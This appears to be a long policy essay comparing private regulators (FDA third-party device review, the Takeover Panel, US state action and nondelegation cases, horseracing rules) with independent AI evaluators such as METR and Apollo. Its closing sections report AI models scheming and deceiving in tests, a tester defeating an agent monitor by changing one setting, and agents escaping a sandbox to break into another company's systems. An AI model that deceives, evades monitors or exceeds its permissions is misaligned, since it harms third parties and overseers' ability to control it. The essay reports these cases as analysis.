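The Medical Device Manufacturers Association has asked for reforms to end re-reviews, according to FDA minutes. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 has the same objective, as did the agreements of 2017 and 2022. It provides for training, access to redacted reviews, audits and published performance figures, most of which the 2018 plan had already proposed. FDA minutes show that in early 2026 the two sides agreed to drop the current agreement's commitment to an independent assessment. Without it, an outsider is less likely to find out whether the new efforts work.

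The FDA can go further than retraining and withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. Its *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists one such withdrawal, that of Accelerated Device Approval Services in August 2021.

Re-review is wasteful, but it could help answer Davis. Two reviewers assess the same file, so differences in their conclusions cannot come from one of them having easier cases. The FDA could publish how often its staff found a serious problem that the private reviewer had missed. To make the test fairer, it could hide the private recommendation from some of its staff until they had reached their own view. However, the results would apply only to the simpler devices in the programme, not to devices such as heart valves.

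### When better-off users leave first

People with easy cases sometimes also have more money. Trubek and Alves worried that the ways around Brazil's weak law schools mostly serve richer students. In their reply, Prado and Trebilcock recall Hirschman's example of American parents who escape a bad public school by moving to a wealthier neighbourhood or paying for a private school. The public school then has to rely on the weaker voice of the families who stay. Something similar could happen in regulation if large companies with well-prepared applications left for a private reviewer and small companies stayed with an agency that had less money and fewer influential critics.

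Prado and Trebilcock's remedy, funding that follows the user, would let poorer students leave too, but the size of the grant matters. If the government in the worked example paid 2.2 for every application, the newcomer could collect 154 for easy cases that cost it 70, so cream-skimming would be even more profitable than before. Paying 1 for an easy case and 5 for a hard one would remove that incentive. But someone would have to judge the difficulty in advance, and reviewers would be tempted to label easy cases as hard.

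Another remedy is to require private reviewers to take all cases. A newcomer that charged 1.5 and received the same mix of cases as the agency would lose 0.7 on each application, so it could undercut the agency only if it were more efficient. The requirement is hard to enforce, because a reviewer can deter difficult applicants with long waits or advertise only to easy ones. It could also be dangerous for medical devices if it forced private reviewers to assess implants without the necessary expertise or access to confidential data.

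The agency could also set its fees according to the cost or risk of each case. If it charged 1 for easy applications and 5 for hard ones, a newcomer could attract easy applicants only by charging less than 1. Applicants with hard cases would lose their subsidy, which may be undesirable if, for example, they are small companies developing devices for rare diseases. A levy of 1.2 on every easy application, whoever reviewed it, could preserve the subsidy. The seventy levies would raise 84, exactly enough to cover the shortfall on the hard applications.

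The economist Matthew White (1995), in *Regulating Bypass*, studied a related problem in telecommunications and electricity, where customers of a regulated monopoly may leave for an unregulated supplier. The regulator in his model does not know how much each customer would pay to stay. Its best policy is to charge everyone the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) plus a fixed charge that reflects how likely each group is to leave. Presumably the groups most likely to leave would pay less, which might keep them but could favour better-off users. Even under this policy, customers are more likely to leave than if the regulator had full information.

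Any remedy that costs the incumbent money gives it more reason to fight reform, a problem that Prado and Trebilcock call "something of a conundrum". If the incumbent wins, the old system becomes more entrenched, and the alternatives remain available mainly to people who can pay for them.

Matching payments to the difficulty of each case eases this problem. An agency that receives 1 for an easy case and 5 for a hard one loses 70 in income when the easy applicants leave, but it also saves 70 in costs, provided it can move or dismiss the staff who did that work. The staff may still object, but the agency no longer has to cover a shortfall of 84.

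## How do courts decide whether a private body performs a governmental function?

The FDA makes the final decision on every device that a private reviewer examines, so a manufacturer who dislikes the result can sue a government agency. Many private regulators have no agency above them, and people who feel wronged by one sometimes ask a court to treat it as governmental. The court's test depends on the legal question, which may be whether it can hear a complaint about an unfair decision, whether the constitution binds the private body, whether a legislature could lawfully give that body power, or whether the state is legally responsible for what it did.

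### The Takeover Panel

The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers began policing bids for British companies in 1968. It wrote a code that required bidders to treat all holders of the same class of share alike, and it ruled on complaints. Financial bodies in the City of London appointed most of its dozen or so members, and the Bank of England chose its chairman. No statute gave the Panel any power, and it had no contract with the companies it ruled on. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the senior judge, Sir John Donaldson, said the Panel worked "without visible means of legal support".

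The Panel relied on other bodies to punish breaches of its code. If the Panel found that a member of the Stock Exchange had broken the code, the Exchange treated this as misconduct and could expel the member. The Exchange also had a statutory power to refuse to list a company's shares.

In November 1986 Datafin and Norton Opax were bidding for McCorquodale, a printing firm. Datafin made a final offer of 315p a share. The Kuwait Investment Office then bought about 2.4 million shares at 315.5p and committed them to Norton Opax. The office stood to earn about £350,000 in fees if Norton Opax won and £35,000 if it lost. Datafin complained that the office and Norton Opax were acting together in breach of the code. The Panel found too little evidence of an agreement, so Datafin applied for judicial review, the procedure by which English judges check whether public bodies have acted lawfully and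 fairly.

The Panel argued that judges could review only powers that came from legislation or the prerogative, the Crown's remaining powers under common law. Datafin's lawyer wanted the court to consider what the Panel did and the legal consequences of its decisions, and the judges largely agreed. Lord Justice Lloyd described a scale. Courts can review bodies at one end, whose power comes from statute, but not private arbitrators at the other, whose power comes only from a contract. For bodies in between, he said, judges should consider the nature of the power as well as its source.

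Donaldson thought there might be only two essential elements: something public about the body, and a source of power other than the consent of the people it governs. The Panel had both, because the government had built it into its system for regulating the financial markets, and companies that wanted to make a bid could not avoid its code. Lloyd observed that the City "is not a club which one can join or not at will".

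Datafin still lost, because the Panel had applied the right definition and its finding was reasonable on the evidence. Donaldson added that judges should normally let a takeover go ahead and, if necessary, declare afterwards that the Panel had made a mistake. The brewing company Guinness challenged the Panel soon afterwards and also lost in the Court of Appeal (*R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*). After *Datafin*, companies could therefore challenge the Panel in court, but they had little hope of changing the outcome of a bid.

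### Would the government have stepped in?

Lawyers often associate *Datafin* with the question of whether the government would have had to regulate takeovers if the Panel had not existed. The judges did not quite ask this, though Donaldson came close. He cited a 1983 statement in which the Department of Trade and Industry explained that its rules for securities dealers contained no detailed provisions on takeovers because it preferred to rely on the Panel's code. He also said that nobody would have been surprised if a statute had created the Panel, since comparable markets elsewhere had regulators with a statutory basis. In a textbook chapter, Barnett reads the case as being about functions that a government department could have exercised in the Panel's absence.

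Later judges asked explicitly whether the government would have had to regulate if a private body had not, but a yes was not enough to make the body's decisions reviewable. The Jockey Club, which then ran British horseracing, disqualified the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa, winner of the 1989 Oaks, over a banned substance. When he sought judicial review, the Court of Appeal accepted that the government would probably have had to create a regulator without the club. It still refused to review the decision, because the club's power over him came from a contract and the government had never made the club part of its own system. Arguably, the government had no reason to get involved because the club regulated racing so well.

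The 1983 statement recorded what the government did, so it was better evidence than any guess about what the government would have done without the Panel. English courts now ask more generally whether a decision has a "sufficient public element, flavour or character", a standard that Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* quotes from a later case. The judges who use this standard admit that it is broad and close to circular.

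Courts no longer need this reasoning to review the Panel. A 2004 European Union directive required each member state to name an authority to supervise takeovers. Britain named the Panel, and the Companies Act 2006 gave it powers to make binding rules, demand documents and ask a court to enforce its rulings. City organisations still nominate some of its members, but its power now comes from statute, which puts it at the end of Lloyd's scale where review is certain.

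### State action in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and fair procedure mostly restrain governments, so a private company can usually ignore them. Under the state action doctrine, however, American courts treat a private body as the government in a few situations. Yale Journal on Regulation quotes three examples from the Supreme Court: the body performs a "traditional, exclusive public function", the government compels it to take a particular action, or the two act jointly.

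The public function test matters most for private regulators. The leading recent case concerned cable television in Manhattan. New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City had chosen a private non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run them. The network suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and they sued, arguing that it had violated their right to free speech.

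A federal appeals court sided with the producers because governments usually run public forums. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*. The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) noted that private and public bodies had both run such channels since the 1970s, so the function was not traditionally and exclusively the government's. A function does not meet this test just because a government performs it now or because it serves the public. Running elections and governing a company town, where a single firm owns the streets and houses, both meet the test, but supplying electricity and running nursing homes do not.

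The city's choice of the network did not make the network a state actor. According to Justia's summary, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the majority reasoned that this choice was like giving the network a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which makes a private body a state actor by itself. Heavy regulation does not do so either. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the majority had addressed the wrong question. She argued that the city had a duty to provide the channels and had delegated it to the network, which should therefore have taken on the city's constitutional obligations too.

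Most private regulators would fail the majority's test, because private inspection and certification have long existed alongside the state's. The Takeover Panel would probably have failed it too, since no government department had policed takeovers that way before. One defence of the stricter American rule is that a finding of governmental function has greater consequences in the United States. Judicial review in England leaves a private body free to act within broad limits, while state action doctrine would subject it to constitutional rights designed to restrain governments. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* article calls the whole doctrine arguably incoherent.

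### Giving government power to private bodies

A separate American rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits what Congress can delegate to private bodies. Challenges under the doctrine target the law that grants the power, so it does not matter whether anyone else has traditionally done the job.

The doctrine's best-known case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). A federal law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal set maximum working hours for the whole industry if unions representing more than half the miners agreed. Similar agreements could fix minimum wages in each district. The Supreme Court struck this down because it allowed some companies to regulate their competitors.

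Congress tried a different arrangement, and in 1940 the court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Later courts read the two cases as requiring a private body to be subordinate to an agency that supervises it.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, including for poor and rural customers. A private company administers the fund and estimates how much money the fund will need. Challengers argued that this company was in effect setting a tax. The court disagreed because the company only made recommendations and the FCC decided.

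That was a relatively easy case because the private company did not punish anyone. Three days later, the court sent a harder set of cases, about horseracing, back to the lower courts to reconsider.

### The horseracing cases

Until recently each American state had its own rules for horseracing. In 2020 Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which authorized a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority. Racehorse owners, Texas and others sued. The June 2026 ruling in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) describes how the case developed.

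The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the Authority's rule-making power in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. Congress then amended the Act to let the FTC cancel, change or add to the rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree that the amendment solved the problem, even though the Authority still writes the first draft.

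The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search property, impose fines and ask a court for an order against a racetrack without the FTC's permission. A person it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, and both can review the case afresh. The Sixth Circuit considers the FTC's final say a large part of why the Authority is subordinate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), the court unanimously upheld the Act in December 2025 because the Authority "yields to FTC supervision".

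Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, replied that review at the end comes too late. In one of his examples, private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance made illegal two weeks earlier. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, though it accepted that he had forgotten the buckets were there. The FTC declined to review the penalty. In another case, the Authority fined a woman $55,000 and banned her for four years. She settled before the appeal ended, so the FTC never ruled on it. Penalties also take effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends them. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that let car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later. He thought anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

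This describes enforcement well in practice, because an investigation can do harm that no appeal undoes. But the two halves of the ruling are hard to reconcile. On rule-making, the Fifth Circuit counted safeguards the FTC could adopt, such as delaying a new rule until it had time to review it. On enforcement, the court rejected the trial court's view that the FTC could likewise use its rules to control the Authority, presumably because the Act itself gives enforcement powers to the Authority. If the Fifth Circuit had treated enforcement the same way as rule-making, it might have left the enforcement provisions in place and waited for complaints about particular searches or fines.

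In the same ruling, the Fifth Circuit treated the Authority as a private body that exercises governmental power. A racetrack company had argued that the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must appoint its officers, applied to the Authority's directors. The court disagreed because the government had neither created the Authority nor appointed its directors. It followed *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision about the passenger railway Amtrak.

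Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that this makes constitutional limits easy to avoid. A government could set up a private corporation and give it powers that the government itself was not allowed to use in that way. The objection has force for the Appointments Clause, which is meant to keep powerful officials accountable to the president. But the nondelegation doctrine already addresses part of the problem, since a private body without effective supervision may lose its powers.

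The Supreme Court may settle both disputes. Its docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that in May 2026 Oklahoma and others asked it to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. Supreme Court Report lists a later petition on the Appointments Clause from Gulf Coast Racing, the racetrack company. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had not yet issued its new ruling when the Fifth Circuit decided. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported in June that the Act remained in effect, although an injunction stopped the Authority from enforcing it in Louisiana.

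### Acting for an absent state

Under international law, a state is generally not responsible for the acts of private persons. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 5 covers bodies that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that runs a prison. Article 9 covers people who do the state's work without being empowered to, because its officials are missing.

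Article 9 has three conditions. The person must in fact exercise governmental authority, do so "in the absence or default of the official authorities", and act in circumstances that call for somebody to exercise it. The Commission expected such cases to be rare, arising from events such as revolution, war or occupation. Its commentary says it is enough for officials to have stopped performing a particular function, for example because the state has lost control of one area, even if the state has not collapsed completely.

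In February 1979, during the Iranian revolution, revolutionary guards took Kenneth Yeager, an American working in Iran, from his home and held him for several days before he left the country. Guards at Tehran airport also took his money. Iran argued that the guards were not yet part of the state. In 1987, a tribunal that Iran and the United States had set up to settle such claims held Iran responsible, partly because the guards had been doing the work of immigration and customs officers and the new government had tolerated it.

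The Commission did not define governmental authority. It said that what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions, and that the relevant factors include the content of the powers, how the body got them, their purpose and whom the body answers to. So the rule could apply to a private inspector in one country but not to an identical one in another.

### One inspector under five tests

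The table sets out the tests courts use, though for state action it covers only the public function test. The nondelegation row differs from the others because a finding that the body performs a governmental function removes its power instead of adding to its duties.

| Test | Question asked | What triggers a yes | What follows from a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English judicial review | Can a court review the body's decisions? | A public element, such as a place in the government's own system, and power that does not come only from consent | A court can check that its decisions are lawful, rational and fair |
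| US state action | Does the Constitution bind the body? | A function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed | People can enforce constitutional rights against it |
| US private nondelegation | Has Congress given government power to a private body without enough supervision? | The body makes or enforces binding rules and is not subordinate to an agency | A court strikes down the provisions that gave it the power |
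| US Appointments Clause, as the Fifth Circuit applied it | Is the body part of the government? | The government created it and appoints its directors | Directors with significant federal power need a constitutional appointment |
| International law, Article 9 | Is the state responsible for the body's acts? | It exercised governmental authority because officials were absent or not acting, and the situation called for this | The state must answer for those acts as if its officials had done them |

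Suppose insurers set up a non-profit institute to inspect fairground rides. A state inspectorate has the same job, but budget cuts have left it with almost no staff. The minister has dropped a plan for new safety rules and announced that the government will rely on the institute's. Local councils refuse a site to any ride the institute has failed. The institute fails a big wheel without letting its owner see the evidence. The owner has no contract with the institute and never agreed to its rules.

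An English court would probably review the decision because the minister's announcement resembles the 1983 statement about the Takeover Panel, the councils use public powers to punish the owner, and the institute's power doesn't rest on the owner's consent. If the court found the procedure unfair, the institute might have to inspect the wheel again and show the owner its evidence.

In the United States, the owner would probably lose under the public function test, because private firms have long inspected machinery for insurers. The owner would have a better chance suing the council, which the Constitution already binds. The Appointments Clause would not help the owner, because insurers founded the institute and choose its directors. A nondelegation claim would fail because Congress has given the institute no power. The result could change if Congress made the institute's certificate compulsory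 and let it search fairgrounds and fine owners, with a federal agency able to cancel the fines on appeal. Based on the reasoning in the horseracing cases, the Sixth Circuit would probably accept that arrangement and the Fifth would not.

Under Article 9, a shortage of inspectors would probably not count as an absence or default of the authorities, because the government is still working and has chosen to rely on the institute. The article could apply if a civil war drove the officials out of one province and the institute's staff there started closing dangerous rides and seizing the machinery. If one ride belonged to a foreign company, the company's home government might be able to hold the state responsible for any mistreatment of the company, even though no official had asked the institute to act.

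## Do independent AI evaluators perform a governmental role?

Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test AI developers' models or examine their safety practices. They do some of a government inspector's work, but usually only at the developer's invitation, and a developer that dislikes their findings can usually ignore them.

### Private evaluators and state institutes

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could cause great harm by acting outside human control. It tests models before release, measures the length of tasks they can complete alone, and investigates incidents. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group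 says*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests AI models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. In 2025 it tested an early version of the American developer Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version.

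Some governments have their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. They run many of the same kinds of tests as METR and Apollo, and have gained access mainly through agreements with developers rather than legal powers. But taxpayers fund them, they answer to ministers or the president, and their staff can consult intelligence agencies about weapons and cyberattacks.

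The private and public evaluators also work together. METR lists a partnership with the UK institute and says it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models.

### Five regulatory tasks

Regulation combines at least five tasks: setting standards, inspecting, publishing findings, permitting or forbidding, and penalizing violations. The table shows who performs each one for the most advanced AI models.

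| Task | METR and Apollo | UK and US institutes | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the yardstick | Design tests | Design tests and write guidance | Decides which results require more safeguards |
| Inspecting | Yes, mostly by invitation | Yes, mostly by agreement | Yes, with full access |
| Publishing findings | Yes, within agreed limits | Some of them | Yes, and chooses what to include |
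| Permitting or forbidding | Can only advise | Can only advise | Decides whether to release the model |
| Sanctioning | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, or a word with another agency | Can discipline its own staff |

Evaluators and developers each set part of the standard used to judge AI models. METR can devise a way to measure a dangerous ability, but a company's own safety policy usually sets the limit for that ability. When METR judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold, it applies a rule that Anthropic wrote and can change.

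Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 shows that evaluators lack the power to permit or forbid a release. Apollo advised against releasing an early version of the model, but depended on Anthropic to follow that advice. A drug regulator that reached the same conclusion about a drug could have kept it off the market.

The UK and US institutes are part of the state, but in this table they look much like private evaluators. Neither has licensed models or fined developers, so a government body can lack the powers people associate with a regulator.

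### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its most ambitious inspection so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything would soon slow progress. METR thought the public needed to know because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could suddenly produce dangerous abilities.

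METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data it saw included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, though these excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

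The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

That estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

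Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team still disagreed.

It was harder to say how much of this was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Part of the evidence came from staff using the most capable internal model, who reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found these reports difficult to interpret. Progress as a whole had only doubled, so either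 people overestimate how much AI helps them, or speeding up one person's tasks does much less for the whole project.

METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as new data arrived. It also found that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models, though there were signs this might change soon.

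METR said it might have underestimated the acceleration if automation was about to spread further, or overestimated it if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 had been unusually slow. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, so the doubling may not hold for vaguer work.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. It concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

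Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors a "roadmap", which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could make it too, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

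Bot Mutiny mentions two other problems. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version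 that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

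This was the second time in a year that METR had criticised Anthropic's account of the same subject. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions.

### Which institution would an evaluator bypass?

A bypass requires a dominant institution that already performs the function. For AI evaluators, that institution could be a state regulator or the developer assessing its own systems, or it may not exist.

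Independent AI evaluators are unlikely to be taking over a state regulator's role in the United States, because no federal agency has to approve an advanced model before its release. KSL reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. The European Union does have a regulator, and a developer that hires an outside evaluator must still satisfy it. The evaluator there complements the regulator, much as a private auditor complements the state inspector, who still has to inspect a dairy that the auditor has visited.

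The developer's own assessment is a better candidate, since most information about AI risks comes from it. It also has an obvious fault, because the company is judging itself. METR leaves this assessment in place, has its own management, and works lawfully. In November, a reader who wanted to know how fast Anthropic was moving could choose between two answers, "not yet by a factor of 2" and "around twice", so METR was arguably a bypass for that reader.

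METR's review was closer to a complement for Anthropic, because the company still had to write its risk report and the review used that report and the company's data. The theory also assumes that the dominant institution serves citizens in some way, and a company's assessment of its own products is an odd fit for that description. The fit is best where a government has in effect left that assessment to the company.

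Some of METR's work was a job nobody else was doing. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get around the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. No state inspector had examined these systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment, meaning one in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's. The tester found that changing a single setting could cause a monitoring system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it.

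On balance, independent evaluators fill a gap left by the state and complement developers' own assessments. Poupatempo put pressure on the old offices by attracting their users, but METR cannot put pressure on a regulator this way because none exists. There is also no older inspectorate to compare METR with, so it can easily look good merely because the alternative is no evaluation at all.

Private bodies that fill a regulatory gap can also delay the creation of a public regulator, because politicians may think the problem is already being handled. Tusikov listed pre-empting public regulation as one motive for private rules. SE Gyges, a critic of the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic had cited METR's presence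 as a reason not to regulate. But worrying findings published by inspectors can also strengthen the case for regulation, as those in METR's November report may do.

If a government created a regulator, the same evaluators could become its contractors, its critics or a way around it without changing how they work.

### How developers respond

Developers are incumbents just in the sense that they used to be the only ones assessing their own systems, so the terms "boycott", "co-option" and "cream-skimming" need some care here.

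Anyone can test a public model to some extent, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats. Cutting off their access is a boycott, and threatening to sue them is obstruction. A developer that kept evaluators away from its unreleased models and internal records would also be boycotting them. The boycott would probably succeed because only the developer can provide that access, just as only Brazil's federal police could supply passports.

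The developers' usual reason is security. A thief with an evaluator's credentials might copy a model or remove its safeguards. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments reduce this danger because evaluators can work in the developer's offices and on its machines.

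They also point out that a voluntary system penalises the developers who take part. A company that admits inspectors may see its failures published, and a court might order the inspectors to hand over their notes. A company that refuses avoids both risks, so even a well-meaning developer has a reason to wait until its competitors must admit inspectors too.

METR saw most of what it asked Anthropic for, so "boycott" is too strong a word for how Anthropic treated it. The dropped check on computing power comes closest to one, because Anthropic refused to supply evidence on one question that outsiders have little chance of answering themselves.

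In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

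A short visit alone does not fit any of the three words. Few organisations can do this work, and they have few staff to spare. Developers must also take engineers and lawyers away from other jobs, which slows them down against their competitors. A developer that deliberately allowed too little time, hoping inspectors would miss something, would be obstructing them. There is no sign of that here, although the limits on access made the six days less useful.

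**Control over publication.** Developers have given METR very different terms, even within a single year.

| Engagement in 2026 | What METR could examine | Who controlled the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering four developers | Internal models and non-public evidence | Developers approved the release of non-public evidence but could not edit the report |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
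| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and staff, over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Systems open to the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

The developers in the first row were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with exceptions it notes, none of them held back further information that mattered to its conclusions. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* adds that each company received a private report. The terms in the second row come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who made minor wording changes after feedback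 from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

The last row shows the newest terms. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

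Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

Co-option describes the lowest tier well. The evaluator gets access it wants, and in return the developer gets a say over the findings. The evaluator may also hope to move to a higher tier, since Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. The term fits the top tier less well, because METR can publish unfavorable findings and complain about redactions.

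The November redactions were somewhere in between. Anthropic did not stop METR from saying that progress had doubled or that the August report was misleading. But when readers can't see the evidence for a conclusion, they have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, and METR has a reason to be careful with the company hosting it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

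Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. The FDA expects its private reviewers to report manufacturers that shop around for a lenient one, but nobody in AI has a similar duty. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to pass the tests required of accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of those people.

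A developer could co-opt evaluators by continuing to invite those who please it. METR criticised Anthropic in May and had more access by August, which is evidence that this has not happened so far. A right to refuse particular inspectors also does not make an inspection worthless. Charnock and colleagues note that countries can reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, Anthropic could replace METR entirely, while a country cannot replace the agency.

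The developer decides which questions go to outside evaluators and which it keeps for itself, and it can change that division whenever it likes. Most outside testing has been of the simpler kind, in which evaluators send questions to a model over the internet, while only the developer knew how its own staff used the model and what safeguards it had inside the company. "Cream-skimming" is the wrong term for most of this, even though evaluators mostly got the easier questions, because it describes an institution that avoids costly work, and developers kept the internal questions because the answers were secret. The November assessment also gave METR one of the hardest questions.

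### How governments respond

Governments have built public evaluators, signed testing agreements and made use of private findings.

The UK founded its institute in 2023, the same year METR became an independent organisation, so the institute was not an imitation of METR. It has also published embarrassing results from its own work. In July 2026 it described 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

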